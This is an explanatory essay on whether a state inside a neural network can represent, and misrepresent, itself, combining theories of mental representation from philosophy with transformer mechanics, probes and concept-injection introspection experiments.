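# How a neural network state could misrepresent itself, and how to test for it

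## What it means for a network state to represent itself, rightly or wrongly

A state of a neural network represents itself if its content concerns that very state. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, where several theories of consciousness hold that a conscious mental state represents itself as well as the world. Anyone who applies such a theory to an artificial network needs a way to distinguish self-representing states from the network's many other states. Self-identity is not enough, because everything is identical with itself, including a rock, and few people would say that a rock represents itself. A common further requirement is the possibility of error, since a representation can be wrong about what it represents, but nothing can be wrong merely by being what it is. Applying this requirement to a network means asking whether a pattern of numbers inside it could be wrong about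 itself.

### The numbers inside a language model

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. The units' values for a given input form an *activation pattern*. The units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each *token position*.

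The vector at a position does not start afresh at each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a shared channel, the *residual stream*, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. A layer makes two additions. Its attention module brings in material from other positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then works on each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling:

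vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth equals the input token's vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point.

A *state* here is the value of this vector at one layer and one position. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the same vector as an example and splits the network into the layers below it, which produce the state, and the layers above it, which use the state to predict the next token. The layers above are the state's *downstream reader*.

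Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a layer that records something about the vector also changes it. Suppose layer 20 computes a number from the vector it receives and adds that number to the stream. If the number describes anything, it describes the vector before the addition, but layer 21 receives a slightly different vector. So a claim that a state represents itself has to specify the layer, and it may mean only that one part of the state describes the rest.

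### Vehicle, target and content

Suppose a car's fuel gauge reads full while the tank is half empty. The needle at its position on the dial is the *vehicle*, which does the representing. The petrol in this car's tank is the *target*, which the needle represents. The *content* is the condition the needle represents the target as being in, which here is full.

Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, used the same instrument to separate what a device represents from how it represents it ("topic and comment", in Dretske's phrase). The distinction helps explain error. A gauge that reads full when its tank is half empty is wrong only because it is still a gauge for that tank. If the needle were wired to a neighbour's full tank instead, the same reading would be right.

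Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, stresses that a vehicle is a physical state or structure with causal powers, distinct from the content it has. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, targets, and attitudes*, built a theory of error on the notion of a target. Harding applies the distinction between vehicle and content to networks, where the natural vehicle is a pattern of activations (strictly, in Harding's usage, the set of activations across all the inputs of a task). In Harding's invented example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher proposes that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, the vehicle is some activation pattern in BERT, the target is the word "waltzes" in that sentence, and the content is that the word is a verb.

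Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation", and on that usage the question of error hardly comes up. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a stricter definition, on which a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour concerning the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. A state carries information about a feature if, roughly, knowing the state reduces one's uncertainty about the feature. The other three conditions narrow the definition most. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone navigating by the map doesn't use that information, so the map represents streets and not ink supplies.

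A state that only carried information could not be wrong, because information, in the terminology of *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), is always true, whereas a representation may be false. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image and at first reaches to the left for things on the right. The wearer's visual system still carries as much information about where things are as anybody else's, because the flip rearranges the image without removing anything. One has to look at what the rest of the system does with the state to find the mistake.

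### One state or two

*Higher-order theories* of consciousness start from an idea many people find natural, that a conscious state is one we are aware of being in. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, explain this awareness by a second mental state that is about the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* illustrates the motivation with an absent-minded driver, who steers around obstacles, and so must see them, but is apparently not conscious of the road. On the higher-order view, the driver lacks a second state about the seeing. The two states are distinct and either can occur without the other, which explains in outline how error is possible. The second state can misrepresent the first, or occur when there is no first state.

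*Self-representational theories*, or same-order theories, need only one state, which represents both the world and itself. In part-whole versions, one part of a complex state represents another part. In identity versions, an undivided state represents both the world and itself. Only in part-whole versions are the representing part and the represented part separate, so they can again fail to match. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Picciuto's objection that a perception of green could combine with the judgement that one is experiencing yellow.

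Identity versions have a different problem. They must explain what makes an activation pattern *about* itself, since every pattern is identical with itself. Levine, reviewing a book in which Uriah Kriegel defends a self-representational theory, argues that causal accounts of representation are little help here. On a simple causal account, a petrol gauge's needle represents the petrol because the petrol level causes the needle's position, but states do not cause themselves. Levine remarks that on such a view either everything represents itself or nothing does. Accounts based on information don't help either, because every state, including a rock's, leaves no uncertainty about its own value and so carries complete information about itself.

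Levine allows that an account based on functional role (roughly, what the rest of the system does with the state) might work, though it would have a drawback for Kriegel's theory. A network at least has something such an account could appeal to, since every state below the final layer is input to a later layer.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a state consists of three numbers, and we treat the first two as the coordinates of an arrow. If they are 3 and 4, the arrow is 5 units long. Does the state represent that length?

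The state may contain *no representation of the property*. Suppose the third number is 5, but the later layers use it only to decide whether to print a comma. Its match with the arrow's length is then a coincidence, and the arrow has a length without representing it, as the rock has a weight. An observer could work out the length from the 3 and the 4, but that would not make the state represent it.

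Suppose the later layers divide the first two numbers by the third, as a network might do to scale arrows of any size to length 1. These layers treat the third number as the arrow's length. When the third number is 5, the division gives an arrow of length 1, and the state contains an *accurate representation*. Its *claimed value*, the length it represents the arrow as having, equals the *actual value*.

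If the third place holds 9 and everything else stays the same, the division yields an arrow about 0.56 units long, and any later computation that depends on a standard size goes wrong. This is *misrepresentation* because the target exists, but its claimed value is 9 and its actual value is 5.

An *empty representation* has no target. Suppose the later layers use the third number as the length of a different arrow, the one at the question mark's position, but the text contains no question mark. Baker and colleagues describe an equivalent case in which a hand grasps at empty air because some internal state has the effects it would have if an object were there.

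A *self-directed state*, one whose target is itself or a part of itself, can be empty in fewer cases than a state about something else. If the target is the whole state, it exists whenever the vehicle does. Even a part of a vector can hardly be missing, because every coordinate always has a value, even if that value is zero. Suppose part of a state represents the "ocean" pattern in that state as strong, but there is no such pattern. Whether this is an empty representation of the pattern or a misrepresentation of the state depends on which one we take to be the target.

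In the arrow example, the third number describes only the other two, so the state is not fully self-directed. Suppose the third number stood instead for the length of the entire state, itself included. With the numbers 3, 4 and r, the true length is the square root of 25 + r², which is always greater than r, so a state of this design could never be right about its own length. If the code were changed so that the third number stood for twice its value, the state would be right when r is about 2.89 and wrong otherwise. Calling the state right or wrong assumes that the later layers determine what the third number stands for. Someone who thinks that a state represents itself simply by being itself would reject that assumption.

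### Two questions, and tools for the second

Whether a self-directed state can be wrong at all is largely a matter of argument about what fixes a state's target and content. Showing that a particular state is wrong requires comparing the value it represents itself as having with its actual value. Networks are unusual in that the actual value is easy to get, at least for a property as simple as length, because an experimenter can copy out the numbers. The represented value is harder to get, since it depends on how the downstream reader uses the state.

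A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun from the vector at its position. A successful probe shows that the classifier can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. Both Barez and colleagues and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) urge care in interpreting such results. A flexible enough probe could recover the arrow's length from the comma-printing state as easily as from the accurate one.

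*Concept injection* intervenes on the state instead. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that concept. Lindsey then added the vector to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a warning that half of the trials are controls with no injection.

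Because the experimenters know what they added, they can score the model's answer. The answer is a *false alarm* if it reports a change that did not occur, a *miss* if it fails to report one that did, and a *wrong identification* if it reports a real change but misdescribes it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models in Lindsey's study, detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of injection trials at the most favourable layer and strength. But each answer is a sentence produced by a long computation that starts from the altered state, so it can be false even if no state along the way misrepresented itself.

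## Why a state that is about itself seems unable to be wrong

A fuel gauge can be wrong because the needle and the petrol are separate things, so one can change while the other stays put. A state that is about itself seems to leave no such opening, since only one thing is involved. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

1. The state represents itself, so it is its own target.
2. The state is identical with itself.
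3. The state has every property that it has.
4. Therefore the state cannot differ in any respect from its target.
5. Therefore the state cannot misrepresent its target.

We can call this the *argument from identity*. The first three lines establish the fourth, but the step to the fifth fails because it treats misrepresentation as a difference between a representation and its target. A fuel gauge's needle is thin, solid and red, and petrol is none of these, yet the gauge may be accurate. Accuracy depends on whether the content fits the target, not on whether the vehicle resembles the target.

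A little notation shows what the argument lacks. Let P(t) be the set of properties that the target t has, and let A(s) be the set of properties that the state s represents its target as having. The state is accurate if everything in A(s) is also in P(t). If the state is its own target, then t = s, so the state is accurate if everything in A(s) is also in P(s). But lines 1 to 3 imply nothing about A(s). To reach line 5 we need another premise:

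3a. The state represents itself as having a property only by having that property.

Given 3a, nothing can get into A(s) without already being in P(s), and error is indeed impossible. A stronger premise, that the state represents itself as having *every* property it has, would let rocks back in. The weaker 3a is enough, and it allows a state to represent some of its properties and not others. (Kidd's argument about self-representation starts from a different assumption, that the content of such a state is identical with its object.)

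### Two sentences about themselves

Premise 3a is false of some ordinary sentences. "This sentence has five words" is true, but "This sentence has four words" is false, because it also has five. Lines 1 to 3 hold of both sentences. The false one is its own target, is identical with itself, and has every property it has, including having five words. The words "this sentence" determine which thing the sentence is about, and identity can help only with that. The error is in the words "has four words", which represent the sentence as having a property it lacks.

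Without the second part, only "This sentence" is left, which picks something out but attributes nothing to it, so it can't be right or wrong. If a state represents itself simply by being itself, then at most it picks itself out, as the word "this" could, without attributing anything to itself.

Identity does rule out one kind of mistake. In an example from *Experiential Awareness*, Marta sees an arm in a cast, believes she is looking in a mirror, and concludes that her arm is broken. She may be wrong about whose arm it is. If she thinks "I am in pain", she can't make the same mistake about whose pain it is. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called this immunity to error through misidentification. Marta can still make other errors, since the red apple she seems to see may be green, or may not exist. *Experiential Awareness* stresses that a person who represents herself is a different case from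 a state that represents itself. But in both cases, the guarantee covers only which thing is represented, so the representation can still be wrong about what that thing is like.

Here is the false sentence in activations. Take a state of three numbers, (6, 2, 9), where the first number is the strength of an "ocean" pattern. Suppose the later layers need to remove the pattern before they answer a question about something else, and do it by subtracting the third number from the first. They thereby treat the third number as the pattern's strength. The subtraction should leave 0 and it leaves −3, because the claimed value is 9 and the actual value is 6. The vector is identical with itself throughout. (The vector that states its own length is another case of the same kind.)

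An objector may fairly reply that English settles what "four words" means, while the third number has content only if the later layers' use of it can give it content. But the argument from identity was supposed to rule out error regardless of where content comes from, and the two sentences show that it doesn't.

### Showing a property by having it

3a is true in some cases, and the standard example is a tailor's swatch. A blue swatch shows its colour by being blue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this relation *exemplification* and defined it as "possession plus reference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, 2005). Because exemplification requires possession, a sample can't exemplify a property it lacks. Elgin points out in *Making Manifest* (2011) that a swatch of seersucker cannot exemplify herringbone tweed, because it isn't herringbone tweed.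 A customer might mistake it for herringbone, but that would be an error in the customer's interpretation.

Exemplification requires reference, so a rock does not exemplify a property merely by having it. A blue tweed swatch in a tailor's shop is usually also square and frayed at the edges, but it does not exemplify squareness or fraying. Which properties it exemplifies depends on the system in which people use it, and tailors use swatches to show colour and texture, not size. Elgin suggests that in another setting the same piece of tweed might exemplify being a good potholder. *Goodman’s Metaphorical Exemplification* therefore describes exemplification as a semantic relation, not an ontological one.

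Swatches do mislead people. If a swatch has faded in a shop window, it still shows its own pale blue correctly, but a customer who orders the cloth gets something darker. Elgin gives a more serious example, in which a mining inspector takes a sample of air from a shaft. The sample exemplifies its own mixture of gases, but the inspector wants to know about the air throughout the mine, which may be different at another depth. In both cases, the error is about something other than the sample.

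On Elgin's account, the swatch refers directly to a property and indirectly to other things that have the property, so strictly speaking it is not a self-directed representation. It becomes one only if someone uses it to show what this very piece of cloth is like. It is unsettled how far Goodman's notion of exemplification covers this use, and *Five Ways of (not) Defining Exemplification* defends a definition on which some of Goodman's theorems about self-reference hold only in a weakened form.

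By the test of possible error, a swatch used in this way does not represent its own colour, because it cannot show itself to have a colour that it lacks. Goodman would still count it as a symbol.

A simple network does the same if its later layers ignore the third number and subtract the first number from itself. The result is always 0, so there is no separate claimed value that could differ from the actual one. In a real model, a later layer might take in the strength of the ocean pattern and make words about the sea proportionally more likely. The strength then has its effect directly, without another value representing it. A layer can also use some properties of a vector and not others. Most transformers rescale a vector before a layer uses it, which removes nearly all trace of its length, so the layer ignores the length, as the tailor ignores the size of the swatch.

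This arrangement is very common in networks, and not every instance involves self-representation. For example, a strong ocean pattern that makes a model write about the sea may well represent the sea, but it need not also represent its own strength.

### Quoting a state

Quotation adds a structure around the thing it displays. In the sentence "'Swan' has four letters", the word itself is present, and the quotation marks make it the topic. Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, builds a theory of consciousness on this model. Suppose someone's visual system contains a perception of a red London bus, but the person is not conscious of it. On Coleman's theory, the perception becomes conscious when it fills the gap in a mental frame of the form "This state is present: '——'". The frame has no sensory content of its own, so all the redness comes from the perception.

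Coleman uses an example to explain why such a frame cannot misquote. Suppose Florence shouted something during an argument. One could report her words, play a recording of them, or ask her to come in and say them again. One could even travel back in time and point to the outburst as it happens. Only in that last case does the utterance present itself, which makes it impossible to misquote her. Coleman also holds that empty quotation is impossible, because a frame with nothing in it isn't a thought, and an awareness of nothing isn't awareness.

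The words "this state is present" are true of anything that fills the gap, so the frame avoids error by attributing very little to the state. Coleman considers a rogue frame with the content "The qualitative opposite of this state is here", placed around a perception of red. Coleman thinks the person would not see green, just as a sign beside a chasm that reads "The geographical opposite of this is here" can't make anyone see a mountain. At most, the person would acquire a false belief about the experience.

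That may be a good defence of the theory as an account of experience, but the sign is still false, even with the chasm right beside it. Having the target inside the representation protects against error only if the frame attributes nothing to the target beyond its presence. A frame with the content "This state is strong: '——'" could be wrong about the state it encloses.

Coleman's frames display what they enclose, as a picture frame displays the picture inside it. Coleman accepts that display is not representation and regards this as an advantage. A naturalistic account of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, and frames that only display their contents avoid that problem.

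Picciuto had earlier proposed a similar structure, "THE STATE <blank>", in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought* (2011), and treated it as a form of representation. The idea comes from David Papineau, who used it to explain how we think about experiences that are already conscious, and later abandoned it. For Picciuto, the frame refers to the state that fills the blank and represents it as one's own. Picciuto holds that the higher-order part cannot diverge from its target because the target is part of it.

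Containment does seem to guarantee *which* state the thought is about. But Picciuto also says the thought represents a perception of a white swan *as* a perception of a white swan, and it is harder to see how containment could guarantee that, because a box's contents don't make its label correct. The guarantee seems secure only on Picciuto's simpler description, where the thought represents the perception just as "my state".

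Neither Coleman nor Picciuto denies that people misjudge their own sensations. A nervous patient in a dentist's chair, for example, may mistake a harmless sensation for pain. Coleman places the mistake in the patient's thought about the experience, which represents the experience but no longer displays it. Picciuto places it earlier, in a first-order state that the patient's mind conceptualises wrongly before the state becomes conscious. On both accounts, the error involves classifying a sensation, not just having one.

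The residual stream is a running total, and a total does not preserve its parts. A total of 7, for example, could come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5. An earlier state survives intact inside a later one only where the intervening layers leave its numbers unchanged. Suppose they leave one number unchanged, and one of them also writes a marker elsewhere in the vector that makes later layers treat that number as the strength of the pattern in this state. This would work like quotation, with the marker as the frame and the number filling the gap. If an attention module carries the number to another token position, the result is a copy, and the copying could alter it.

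### Acquaintance without representation

In *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance*, Williford rejects representation more thoroughly. Williford thinks the best representational theory of consciousness is one on which a conscious state represents itself, since such a state cannot lack a target. But Williford grants that this theory still leaves room for misrepresentation, and proposes that each episode of consciousness is *acquainted* with itself rather than representing itself.

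Acquaintance differs from representation partly in its logic. Someone can represent a pink cloud when there is no pink cloud. Williford defines acquaintance as a relation that a subject (here the conscious episode itself) bears to a field of differing qualities, and so defined, a subject can be acquainted only with something that exists. Suppose you hallucinate purple and pink smoke rising from the stereo speakers. Williford argues that the experience still contains a real difference between purple and pink, and that you are directly aware of that difference while you merely represent the smoke.

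Critics of the idea that a state can be about itself say that a knife cannot cut itself, and defenders answer that a candle flame lights itself as well as the room. Williford concedes that each side will find its own comparison exactly as plausible as the view it supports, so the comparisons settle very little.

Williford rejects the thesis that acquaintance reveals every property of an experience, and suggests that an experience of colour might seem simple and yet be a complex process in the brain. Such an experience would not be wrong about its own structure, because not seeming complex is different from seeming not to be complex. An experience that leaves its complexity hidden hasn't represented itself as simple. If a philosopher concludes that it is simple, the error is in the philosopher's inference.

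So acquaintance, like a bare "this", is safe from error because it attributes nothing to its object. Williford contrasts it with "the representation of oneself as being such and such". Acquaintance guarantees that its object exists, but it can be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

The closest thing to acquaintance in a network is the relation between a layer and its input, since a layer cannot take in a vector that isn't there. The input can also hide complexity. A layer that receives only the total 7 has no access to the numbers that produced it, but it does not thereby treat 7 as having no parts. But Williford denies that a process's functional role makes it conscious, so a layer's use of a vector would not amount to acquaintance in Williford's sense.

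### Thoughts that come true when someone has them

"I am now thinking" differs from these because it attributes a property and still cannot be false. The philosopher Tyler Burge made such thoughts central to an account of self-knowledge, with examples like "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares them to writing. Nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet". In the same way, on Burge's view, nobody can judge that they are thinking that water is wet without thinking it, so the judgement makes itself true.

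Being about itself does not protect a thought from error. The thought "I am not thinking now" is as much about the thinker's present thought as Burge's example is, yet it is false every time anyone thinks it. The difference lies in the content of the two thoughts. Having any thought requires thinking, so "I am thinking" is true whenever someone thinks it, and "I am not thinking" is false.

"I am now thinking" and "two and two make four" both seem to represent something, even though neither can be false. The requirement that a representation could be wrong is more plausible for a whole system of representation than for each content separately. "I am thinking" passes this weaker test because its concepts also occur in "Smith is thinking", which is false whenever Smith isn't. A fabric swatch fails even the weaker test with respect to its own colour, because no swatch, however the tailor uses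 it, shows itself to have a colour it lacks.

Some critics accept that these judgements are infallible but doubt that they amount to knowledge. Suppose a network has a coordinate that is always 1, which later layers treat as a sign that a state is present at this position. The coordinate would be right every time, even if nothing in the network had checked whether a state was present. Because it never varies, it carries no information, so it would not count as a representation on Yetman's definition.

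The guarantee also doesn't extend to judgements about past thoughts. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* recounts an argument by Paul Boghossian about a man, Smith, who is moved without his knowledge to Twin Earth, where a different liquid, "twater", takes the place of water. After some years there, Smith's "water" thoughts are about twater. His judgement "I am thinking that water is wet" is true both before and after the move, because the judgement takes its content from the thought it contains. But suppose someone then tells Smith that he has been switched, perhaps several times, but not when. He cannot tell whether last year's thoughts were about water or twater. If he guesses that they were about the same liquid as today's, he may be wrong.

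### Which properties are safe

Burge's cases suggest a test for any self-directed state. The test is whether a state with the same content could lack the property it represents itself as having. If it couldn't, the state can't be wrong about having that property.

A state that represents itself as existing cannot be wrong about that. Coleman quotes Kriegel's remark that it is incoherent to suppose that a state represents itself to exist when it doesn't, although a state may coherently represent itself to be some way that it is not. A state that represents itself as representing something cannot be wrong either, because in doing so it already represents something. A network state with either content would be correct on every input on which it occurred.

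A state can be wrong about its own strength. In the state (6, 2, 9), the first number is the actual strength and the third is the claimed strength. The third number could be 9 whatever the first number was, so claiming a strength of 9 does not make the actual strength 9.

A state could also be wrong about its origin. Suppose that part of a vector represents the ocean pattern as having come from the user's text. On one run, the user has written about the sea. On another, the user has written about tax, and an experimenter has added an ocean vector that makes the state numerically identical to the first. If the content is the same on both runs, the state is right about itself on the first and wrong on the second, and nobody could tell the two cases apart by inspecting the vector alone.

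A state can also be wrong about its own subject matter, as Smith's case suggests. One part of a vector might label the rest as being about Paris in France, while later layers use the rest to answer questions about Paris in Texas. Because the label is part of the same state, the state would be misrepresenting itself.

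## What gives a self-directed state a standard it can fail to meet

The vector (6, 2, 9) counted as wrong about itself because later layers, when they subtract its third number from its first, treat 9 as the strength of an ocean pattern whose actual strength is 6. To call the state wrong, we need a reason for 9 to mean 9 even when the pattern's strength is 6, and that reason can't depend on how well the two numbers match now. Without such a reason, we could say that the third number represents whatever strength the pattern has at the moment. Then 9 would mean 6 here, and the state would be right whatever numbers it contained.

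### Why causes and correlations are not enough

On the simplest proposal, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes she is looking at a cat. Since a small fox can cause the belief, its content has to be something like "a cat or a small fox", which makes the belief true. Anything else Joan mistook for a cat would be added to the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is a set of alternatives joined by "or".

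*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) explains why correlations don't solve the problem. An object in the sky is more likely to be an eagle or a crow than to be an eagle. So if a state represents whatever it makes most probable, it will represent a longer list of possibilities over a shorter one. For our vector, the list might be "the pattern has strength 9, or it has strength 6 and the third number is too high".

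### A bacterium and a bar magnet

In 1986 Dretske looked for a better standard in biology. In Dretske's terminology, a state *indicates* a condition only if the condition holds and the state guarantees it under certain background circumstances, so nothing can indicate falsely. But an organ can fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because natural selection favoured such glands for secreting it. Dretske therefore proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something, which it can fail to do.

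The test case was an ocean bacterium that lives without oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that line it up with the Earth's magnetic field, and in the northern hemisphere it swims towards magnetic north. The field slopes downwards there, so swimming north takes the bacterium down into sediment with little oxygen. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) explains that such bacteria swim south in the southern hemisphere, and that direction also takes them down.

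Suppose someone uses a bar magnet to lead a bacterium up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. Dretske had been looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be one. If the function of the bacterium's internal magnets is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, they misrepresented where those conditions were. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they indicated it correctly, and the bacterium died because that direction didn't lead to oxygen-free conditions. Natural selection is consistent with both descriptions, since the magnets helped the bacterium's ancestors find safe sediment *by* lining them up with the field.

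Adding a second detector wouldn't solve the problem. If the bacterium could also sense light, its internal state might have the disjunctive function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske replied that some creatures can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant condition, so there is no fixed list of signals for their internal state to represent, and its content can only be the condition itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement over whether this works. The reply also seems to imply that innate senses can't misrepresent anything, and Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

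An organism's current behaviour also doesn't show whether it is making a mistake. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution describes a New England bacterium that seeks south while its neighbours seek north. On Dretske's view, whether it is making a mistake depends on what such behaviour did for its ancestors.

The same problem arises for a self-directed state. Suppose layer 20 receives a vector in which the ocean pattern has strength 9, and writes 9 in the third place. In the same step, the layer's other additions reduce the pattern to 6, so the result is (6, 2, 9). The third number is correct if its function is to indicate the pattern's strength in the vector that *entered* the layer, but wrong if its function is to indicate the strength in the vector that now contains it. Both candidate contents in the bacterium's case concerned the outside world, whereas here the state is about itself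 only if the third number has the second function.

### What the user of a signal needs

The philosopher Ruth Millikan instead explains a representation's content by how it is used. On her theory, a representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and evolution or learning has adapted each to the other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them if there is danger and wastes energy if there isn't, so the splash means danger. The splash can mean this without being reliable, as long as it has coincided with danger often enough for diving to help beavers overall.

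The honeybee's dance shows that such contents can be exact. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling sends other bees 400 metres in the direction of the sun. Those flights helped past colonies when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance represents that there is nectar there, and it is wrong if there is none.

By the same reasoning, the bar magnet does make the bacterium's magnets misrepresent, because the bacterium needs oxygen-free surroundings, not magnetic north. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and on Millikan's theory the state that triggers the flick represents food. The philosopher Karen Neander objects to this way of choosing a content because the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. For Neander, the state represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps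 at an inedible pellet has seen it correctly. Neander's view still allows for error, for instance when a frog with brain damage snaps at its own limbs.

We can apply Millikan's method precisely to the subtraction in our network. Call the pattern's strength in the current vector *a* and the third number *r*. The later layer computes *a* − *r*. If its job is to remove the pattern, it succeeds only when the result is 0, so *r* must equal *a*. A third number of 4 therefore represents the strength as 4, and 9 represents it as 9. This also answers the question about layer 20. The later layer subtracts from the current vector, so *r* has to match the current strength, and correctly recording an earlier strength doesn't help.

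Shea worries that relying on consumers may make the reasoning circular. If we treat each layer as the consumer of the layer below, and its output is another representation, we can't say whether the layer has succeeded without already knowing what that output should represent. Shea also doubts that brains divide neatly into producers and consumers. Transformers don't divide neatly this way, since any later layer can read the third number, and two layers might use it for different purposes.

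### A standard left over from training

Shea's own account starts from the outcomes a whole system produces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the system must produce an outcome *robustly*, in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to light just about does. Some process must also have *stabilised* the outcome, usually natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the organism's own survival. A state's content depends on which relation between the state and the world helped the system achieve that outcome.

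Dretske's later work supplied a model for the part about learning. An animal reaches to the right when a light comes on, finds a peanut there, and becomes more likely to reach right the next time it sees the light. The habit formed because the light coincided with peanuts on the right, so the internal state that the light now triggers represents a peanut on the right. If the light comes on when there is no peanut there, that state is wrong.

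Training could do the same for a network. Suppose a language model's training text often contained passages about the sea followed by questions about something else, and the model predicted the answers better when it subtracted the right amount of the ocean pattern. Training would have strengthened the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that perform the subtraction. To explain why the model subtracts today, we would have to mention that *r* matched *a* on those earlier occasions. This explanation also avoids the circle of layers interpreting layers, because it ends with the model's predictions, which training scored against real text.

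If the layers' present behaviour alone determined content, regardless of history, (6, 2, 9) would still be wrong, provided the layers treat the third number the same way on every run. But the layers themselves could never be at fault. Suppose damage makes them subtract twice the third number. If present behaviour determines content, 3 now means 6, and the state (6, 2, 3) is accurate. If training determines content, 3 still means 3, so the state (6, 2, 6) is accurate and the fault lies in what the layers do with it, which Baker and colleagues call "misuse".

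Theories that base function on history face a well-known objection. Swampman is an imaginary being created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, and he matches a living person molecule for molecule. On these theories, his brain states represent nothing because he has no history to give them functions. Many people find that incredible. Shea replies that when Swampman first appears, nothing he does counts as a success or failure, so there is nothing yet for contents to explain, but feedback starts to supply a standard as soon as he begins to act. A network whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained model would be in the same position, but a copy of a trained model's file would not, because its weights result from training.

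Shea aims to explain unconscious processes, such as those that keep a person upright on a crowded street, and sets conscious states aside. So a network state could have a standard of this kind, and fail to meet it, without being conscious.

### Four conditions for error

These accounts differ about the frog, but they suggest four conditions a self-directed state must meet before we can sensibly call it wrong.

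*Something other than the current match must determine the content.* Later layers could recalibrate on every run by dividing the first number by the third, multiplying the third by the result, and treating the product as the pattern's strength. With (6, 2, 9) they would get 9 × 6/9 = 6, the actual strength, as they would for any vector whose third number isn't zero. This would prevent errors in the same way as relabelling a clock's dial to show the right time whenever someone looks at it.

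Even when it is settled what a state represents, the state can misrepresent only if the claimed value and the actual value can vary separately. Suppose a program stores the first and third numbers in a single memory cell. Training may have given the third number the job of representing the first, but any change to one is a change to the other, so they can never disagree.

*A mismatch must also be possible while the system is working.* Suppose the two numbers agree at every strength the later layers can handle, and differ only when an engineer makes the pattern so strong that the arithmetic overflows and the model prints gibberish. That mismatch would not count as a mistaken estimate of strength, because the system has broken down. But a system can still work normally in unusual circumstances. Few bacteria ever meet a bar magnet, yet a bacterium near one swims in its usual way. Likewise, an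 experimenter who alters a network's activations can produce a real error, as long as the later layers keep using the numbers as they normally do.

Finally, *the mismatch must affect later processing*. Suppose later layers respond the same way to every third number above 5. Then 6 and 9 have the same effect, and the state represents the pattern only as stronger than 5, which is true. When a mismatch matters, its size often explains the size of the failure. In Shea's example, a man who misjudges the time by fifteen minutes reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left. Similarly, a third number that is 3 too high makes the result of the subtraction wrong by 3. The mismatch needn't affect behaviour every time. Baker and colleagues point out that a working memory may not affect anything the person does, and a model may likewise finish its answer before any layer uses the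 third number.

### Noise, breakdown, silence and imprecision

*Noise* is variation in a state that has nothing to do with what it represents. If the third number wobbles between 5.9 and 6.1 and later layers round it to 6, the noise does no harm. If noise pushes it to 9, the noise makes the state misrepresent the pattern. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, cite an experiment in which monkeys had to report the orientation of an image. On some trials the image contained no oriented signal, yet researchers could predict the reported orientation better than chance from the activity of single neurons in the visual cortex. Random variation in those neurons had apparently caused the monkeys to see an orientation that wasn't there.

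*Breakdown* differs from misrepresentation because it leaves no usable value. A damaged part may instead keep producing values that the rest of the system can use, as in Neander's frog, and those values can be false.

*Silence* is harder to identify in a network, because a coordinate always has some value. Suppose the third number is 0 while the pattern's strength is 6. If later layers subtract the 0 as usual, they treat the pattern as absent, and the state is wrong. If another coordinate acts as a switch that makes later layers skip the subtraction, the state does not represent the strength. Both cases leave the pattern in place and may lead to the same output, so we need to find out whether the network has such a switch to tell them apart.

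An imprecise state can still be true, as "between 5 and 10" is for a strength of 6. A state might also represent a spread of probabilities, say centred on 7 but with a fair chance of 6, and then it is better or worse rather than simply true or false. Pohl and colleagues remark that uncertainty is a feature of a belief or representation, whereas the orientation of an image is a feature of the world. A state that includes a margin of error for its own estimate is therefore partly about itself, and it can be overconfident. If it gives a margin of 1 when estimates of its kind usually miss by 3, the margin is wrong even on a run where the estimate is exactly right. A researcher would have to compare many runs to detect that error.

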